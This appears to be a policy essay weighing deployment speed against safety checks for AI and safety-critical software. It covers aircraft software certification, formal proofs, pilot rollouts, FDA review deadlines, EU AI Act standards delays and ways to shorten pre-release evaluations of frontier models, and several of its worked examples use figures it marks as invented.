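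The simplified model can show how much a backlash matters. Suppose an early launch has a 40% chance of causing a ban that lasts until 2045 (an invented figure), after which the cars spread as in the late scenario. A ban would cut the lives saved from 840,000 to about 300,000, so the early launch would save 624,000 on average. If five more years of preparation reduced the chance of a ban to 10%, the average would rise to 656,000, even though each year of delay means about 29,000 fewer lives saved. If preparation reduced the chance only to 20%, the average would be 617,000, and the early launch would be slightly better. Either option would save far more lives than waiting until 2040.

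Waymo kept operating and growing after Cruise's crash, which suggests that the public and regulators can distinguish between companies when they have reliable information about each. Prompt and complete crash reports can protect public trust without delaying the deployment of safe cars.

### How aircraft software earns a certificate

Aviation already requires more proof for software whose errors could do more harm. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has five levels. At the highest level, for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft, developers must meet 71 objectives. They must meet 26 for software that could cause only minor problems, and none for software with no effect on safety.

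At the highest level, developers write down what the software must do, link every piece of code to one of those requirements and test them all, with independent staff checking much of the work. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the code allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. Testers then need one run where both conditions hold, one where only the wheel condition fails and one where only the throttle condition fails.

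Inspectors look at an airliner's code and how the developers wrote it because test flights alone can't provide enough evidence that it is safe. Regulators want failures that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would require a thousand test aircraft to fly non-stop for about 340 years without such a failure.

Neural networks fit this system badly. Their behaviour depends on weights learned from data, and engineers cannot link a particular weight to a written requirement. The program that runs the network is mostly multiplication and addition, so processing a single image can run nearly all of its code, and complete test coverage shows very little about how the network behaves. Retraining can change the network's behaviour on any input, so developers must gather much of the evidence again, though regulators can approve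 some kinds of update in advance.

One way around this is to use ordinary software to enforce limits on the network. For example, a network could propose a flight path while a small certified program checks that the path stays above a safe height and takes over if it doesn't. The certificate then covers the height limit, whatever the network proposes, but not whether the route is a good one.

### What a proof of software can guarantee

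A formal proof covers every situation a program might face, while testing checks only some of them. Engineers write a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do, and a computer checks every step of a proof that the program meets it. This used to be too expensive for most software. The researchers who proved the core of the seL4 operating system correct in 2009 needed about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code.

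AI is making proofs much easier to produce. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of specifications and asked them for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 27% to 82% of them, depending on the programming language. In one language, Dafny, success on an established set of problems had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. In early 2026, Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, reported that an AI agent had rewritten zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, and proved that decompressing a file always gives back the original. A buyer doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a proof checker rejects it if any step is wrong.

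But the proof covers only what its specification requires. A program that returned every file unchanged would meet the specification used in the zlib proof because it would lose no data, but it would compress nothing. Proofs also rely on assumptions about everything around the program. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified systems, mostly where the verified code depended on other software.

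With learned systems, the hardest part is often writing the specification. Also in 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small neural networks that help drones avoid collisions, for example that one of them always recommends a sharp right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. They could do this because the inputs were a few numbers, such as distance and angle, and each network had only 300 neurons. Nobody can define a pedestrian that precisely in terms of the pixels in a camera image. A proof that a Cruise car never moves while it detects a person underneath would not have helped the woman in San Francisco, because the car did not detect her.

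As proofs become easier to produce, hospitals may soon be able to get proven conventional software quickly, such as the program that controls an infusion pump or encrypts patient records. An AI that reads scans will still need trials on patients.

### When to start, wait or limit the use

Suppose a diagnostic tool would save 100 lives a year if every hospital used it, but there is a 30% chance that it has a hidden fault and would cause deaths instead. Regulators could let every hospital start now, run a six-month pilot with close follow-up in a tenth of hospitals, or require a year of tests on old records before any patient depends on the tool. All the inputs in this example are invented. If both the pilot and the tests would reveal the fault, the expected number of lives saved over five years under each option is as follows:

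| Situation | Start everywhere now | Six-month pilot | One year of tests first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault costs 200 lives a year; full release reveals it after three years | 170 | 316 | 280 |
| Same fault, but full release reveals it after a month | 345 | 316 | 280 |
| Tool saves 1,000 lives a year; fault costs 200 and takes three years to show | 3,320 | 3,182 | 2,800 |
| Tool saves 100 lives a year; fault costs 20,000 and takes three years to show | −17,650 | 19 | 280 |

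The pilot is best in the first case because it exposes few patients and gives an answer quickly. MASAI worked similarly, although it needed a longer follow-up. Deploying everywhere at once is best if faults show quickly and somebody can withdraw the tool, or if people are dying because they have nothing better. Demanding full proof in those cases leads to more deaths. When the fault could kill 20,000 people a year, even a small pilot is too risky and the slower, verified system is best. Flight controls belong in that group, and so would a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

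Tests on old records can miss a fault that appears only in real use, as happened with Cruise, so a cautious regulator may want a pilot after the tests.

Limited use protects people only if someone actually supervises the system. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, regulators said the driver had relied too heavily on Autopilot, according to Transport Topics. A nurse who has seen seven false sepsis alerts may not look carefully at the eighth. Before starting a pilot program, a hospital should decide who will check the results, how many errors would end the program, and how good the results must be before it expands. Otherwise the hospital can gradually move to full use without finding out whether the tool works.

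## Making checks faster and cheaper

Most waits can be shortened, unlike the two years in which missed cancers appear after a screening trial. Many waits are long only because the checks start late. A developer that finishes a model before inviting outside testers delays its release by the full time they need. If it gives them checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model), they can arrange secure access, learn the model's quirks and run early tests while training continues.

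Testing a checkpoint helps most when it finds a problem, because the developer gains weeks to build a filter. After a good result, testers still have to examine the finished model, since later training can add abilities that the checkpoint lacked. They may also need to test the finished product. CAISI found two faults in ChatGPT Agent only after release, and tests of the checkpoint alone would probably have missed them. Early access also gives more people a chance to leak an unreleased model. Because few test lengths have been published, it is hard to say how many days this approach saves.

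### US drug reviews after 1992

There is far better evidence on giving reviewers a deadline and the money to meet it. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for drug reviews in return for meeting time goals. The goals are now six months for drugs that promise a significant improvement and ten months for others. The fee per application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency doctors.

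Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024), in *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, found that the median time from first submission to approval fell from 26.6 months before the law to 9.9 months after 2012. The fees don't explain all of this, because approval times were already falling. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, found that approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002, and estimated that they would have fallen to 20.4 without the law. The law therefore accounts for about six of the ten months, and most of that gain came in the first five years. Since 2012, more drugs have also qualified for special routes such as the six-month track, which can lower the median even if reviewers work no faster.

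Critics say the deadlines made reviewers careless. Daniel Carpenter of Harvard studied drugs approved from 1993 to 2005, comparing those the FDA approved just before a deadline with others. In his revised figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 deadline drugs later had a severe safety problem (a withdrawal or the FDA's strongest warning), compared with 5% of the other 226. The FDA had found errors in his first version, and he replied that the agency's own records had missed warnings too. The gap remained after his corrections, but the percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs. The gap may also arise because difficult drugs both take longer to review and are more dangerous.

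Reviewers also seem to rush for other reasons. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) describes a study by Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li, who found that approvals surge in December, before holidays and at the end of each month. Drugs approved in these surges were linked to more hospitalisations and deaths, even after the researchers adjusted for disease and priority status. They estimate that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. But the surges don't match the official deadlines, and they also occur in Europe and Asia, so the 1992 law can't be their main cause. The researchers suggest spreading approvals over the year, or giving some drugs from busy periods a second review (Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*).

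Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, found that the law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe lost at most 56,000. The first figure is $18 billion to $31 billion of economic gains converted into life-years, at what works out to $100,000 each, rather than a count of patients who lived longer. Drug companies received $11 billion to $13 billion of those gains. Consumers gained $5 billion to $19 billion, which converts to 50,000 to 190,000 life-years. The law probably helped patients overall, since 56,000 is an extreme upper bound for withdrawn drugs, but by much less than the headline figure. That bound leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale.

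In June 2025, the FDA announced a pilot that aimed to cut drug reviews from 10–12 months to one or two, partly through rolling review, in which staff read finished parts of an application before the company submits the rest. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reports that 12 of the 22 drugs chosen for the pilot have been approved, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

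Some people also suspected that the pilot favoured companies that had met the president's demands, for example on prices. The FDA has awarded no new places since the commissioner who launched the pilot left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the pilot, but the health department denies this. When faster review depends on officials' choices, they can grant it as a favour, and it can end when they leave.

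A regulator also needs enough staff to meet its deadlines. The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026). An AI regulator could charge companies fees to pay for enough staff. A fee of $2.4 million equals about 25 minutes of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, but it would nearly bankrupt a €3 million start-up, so the fee would have to depend on company size. Fees could also make the regulator depend on the companies it reviews. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* links the fees drug companies pay the FDA to a more cooperative relationship between the agency and industry.

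The government would also have to decide what happens when a deadline passes before a check is finished. If the developer may then release its model, an understaffed office could let a dangerous model through without checking it. If the developer must keep waiting, the deadline is only a target, though even that would have helped OpenAI plan the launch of GPT-5.6.

### Approving updates in advance and sharing audits

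Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve certain future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each one must pass and the risks involved. For example, a company whose software finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new machines and release the new version only if it still finds 90% of tumours. If a normal review would take three months, patients get each update three months sooner.

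A badly written plan can let a device get worse over several updates. If the plan allows each version's tumour detection rate to be one percentage point lower than the last version's, five updates can lower the rate from 90% to 85%. Comparing every version with the one the FDA reviewed prevents this. The FDA has had the power to approve these plans for only a few years, so there is little evidence yet on whether devices updated this way are as safe as others.

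Advance approval is harder to apply to frontier models. A developer can say beforehand what a new filter should block, but it can't list the abilities a larger model will have. Advance approval could therefore cover safeguard repairs and small updates, while a much stronger model would need a new review.

Governments can also save time by accepting the same audit. In the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer's quality system can serve regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Each country still decides which devices to allow. If three governments each required a $1 million audit of a frontier developer, the total would be $3 million. One shared audit, plus a hypothetical $100,000 of extra local work for each government, would cost $1.3 million. Sharing the audit would also spare the developer's staff two rounds of interviews.

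The drawback of a shared audit is that everyone relies on one auditor's judgement. If an auditor has a 10% chance of missing a serious fault, three independent auditors would all miss it once in a thousand cases, but a shared auditor would miss it once in ten. Real auditors use similar methods, so separate audits would protect less than this. A shared audit also works only where the rules overlap, and the Illinois audit may not cover everything another government wants to know.

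### Europe's missing standards and assessors

The EU's high-risk rules ran into trouble because the law was ready before the tools and people needed to apply it. The easiest way to comply with the AI Act is to follow a harmonised standard, a technical document that turns the law's general demands into specific steps. Officials then presume that the product complies. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested these standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

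Without a standard, a company has to work out for itself what "accurate" or "robust" means, and an assessor may disagree. According to a text from the Council of the EU, delays to compliance tools and national arrangements made the burden "heavier than expected". Legislators responded by postponing the rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

The extra time may still be too short for medical devices, many of which need approval from an outside assessor called a notified body. Team-NB, which represents these bodies, thinks countries might begin appointing them for AI work only in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to appoint them and assess the devices. The workforce is also shrinking. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports 8% fewer in-house assessors and 21% fewer subcontractors, the first fall in over a decade. Team-NB's members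 would benefit from easier appointments, but the staff figures support their warning.

Even a small shortage of assessors makes the wait grow. Suppose makers submit 1,000 devices a year and assessors can handle 900. After three years, 300 devices are waiting, and a new applicant waits four months before anyone opens its file. Hiring 10% more assessors raises capacity to 990, so the queue still grows, but only by 10 devices a year. Hiring 20% more starts to shrink it. New assessors need training, and if a regulator appoints unqualified ones, it will issue certificates faster but they will be less reliable.

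Legislators can speed up the appointment of assessors. Niestadt describes a proposal to let an assessor apply once and go through a single procedure. The Commission also proposed starting the high-risk rules six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and no later than the current dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for but could arrive before the standards are ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time", and she will be right if the remaining standards are late again.

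### Rules that wait until compliance is cheap

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a 2026 paper from the Institute for Law and AI, suggests that a law could include an "automatability trigger", so that it takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of compliance cheaply. The paper predicts that AI agents will take over much of this work, such as running evaluations, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, writing transparency reports and answering regulators' questions.

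The paper's example is a ban on exporting a model's weights without permission if the model cost over $10 million to train and would greatly help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The ban would begin a month after the US commerce secretary found a tool that could identify such models. The tool would have to be available to every company for at most $10,000 per evaluation, explain its results to human reviewers, and wrongly clear or wrongly flag no more than 1% of models.

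It would be hard to show that a tool meets those error rates. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, testers would need to run it on about 300 of them without a single miss, and that many are unlikely to exist. If five models in 1,000 are dangerous, a tool that only just met those rates would flag about ten harmless models along with those five, so people would still have to check each flagged model.

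The trigger has an advantage over thresholds that exempt small developers, because it limits the cost for every company instead of leaving some unchecked. Thresholds also go out of date. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023. Assuming the price of computing halves every two years, it would cost roughly $25 million in 2027, and a rule based on operations alone would cover much smaller firms. Reasoning models have also weakened the link between training computation and ability, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. Some proposals therefore use a company's total spending on AI.

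But a trigger can make a rule take effect too late. If models that help build pathogens appear in 2027 and the compliance tool in 2029, the public goes two years without the rule's protection. The paper acknowledges this danger. A backstop date like the one the Commission proposed would limit the delay, but it would make companies comply before compliance is cheap.

Costs may also fall more slowly than the paper suggests, because testers keep moving to newer models, a pattern Gundlach and colleagues found in the cost of running benchmarks. A rule triggered by the price of one old test could take effect while the tests companies need are still expensive.

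Some expenses and delays would remain even with excellent AI. Data centres need guards, and some tests need human experts. Software can't shorten a fixed waiting period, such as a six-month hold before a company may distribute a model's weights. It also can't make a trial's results arrive sooner. *FDA Facilitated Regulatory Pathways* reports a median of about seven years between the application to start human trials of a drug and the drug's approval. Even if the FDA reviewed drugs instantly, patients would typically get them less than a year earlier.

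### Ten weeks of checks in six

Suppose a developer puts a finished model through four steps of checks and repairs that take ten weeks when done one after another (the figure is invented). Repairs have to wait for the tests that find the faults, but the other three steps can start at the same time.

| Step | Length | One after another | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own final tests | 2 weeks | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 1–2 |
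| Outside evaluation | 4 weeks | Weeks 3–6 | Weeks 1–4 |
| Government review | 2 weeks | Weeks 7–8 | Weeks 1–2 |
| Repairs and retesting | 2 weeks | Weeks 9–10 | Weeks 5–6 |

The overlapping plan releases the model four weeks sooner with the same amount of testing, but it can waste some work. If the company finds a basic fault in week 2 and spends two weeks fixing it, outsiders have to start again on the new version, and the release slips to week 10. The sequential plan would take 12 weeks in that case, so overlapping still saves two weeks. Repeating a limited outside evaluation would cost a frontier developer little compared with the profit it could lose from a four-week delay.

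The outside evaluation sets the minimum wait before release. Cutting it to three weeks would bring the release forward by a week, but halving the government review to one week would not change the release date. If the evaluators did half their work on a late checkpoint, they would need only two weeks with the finished model, and the developer could release it after four weeks.
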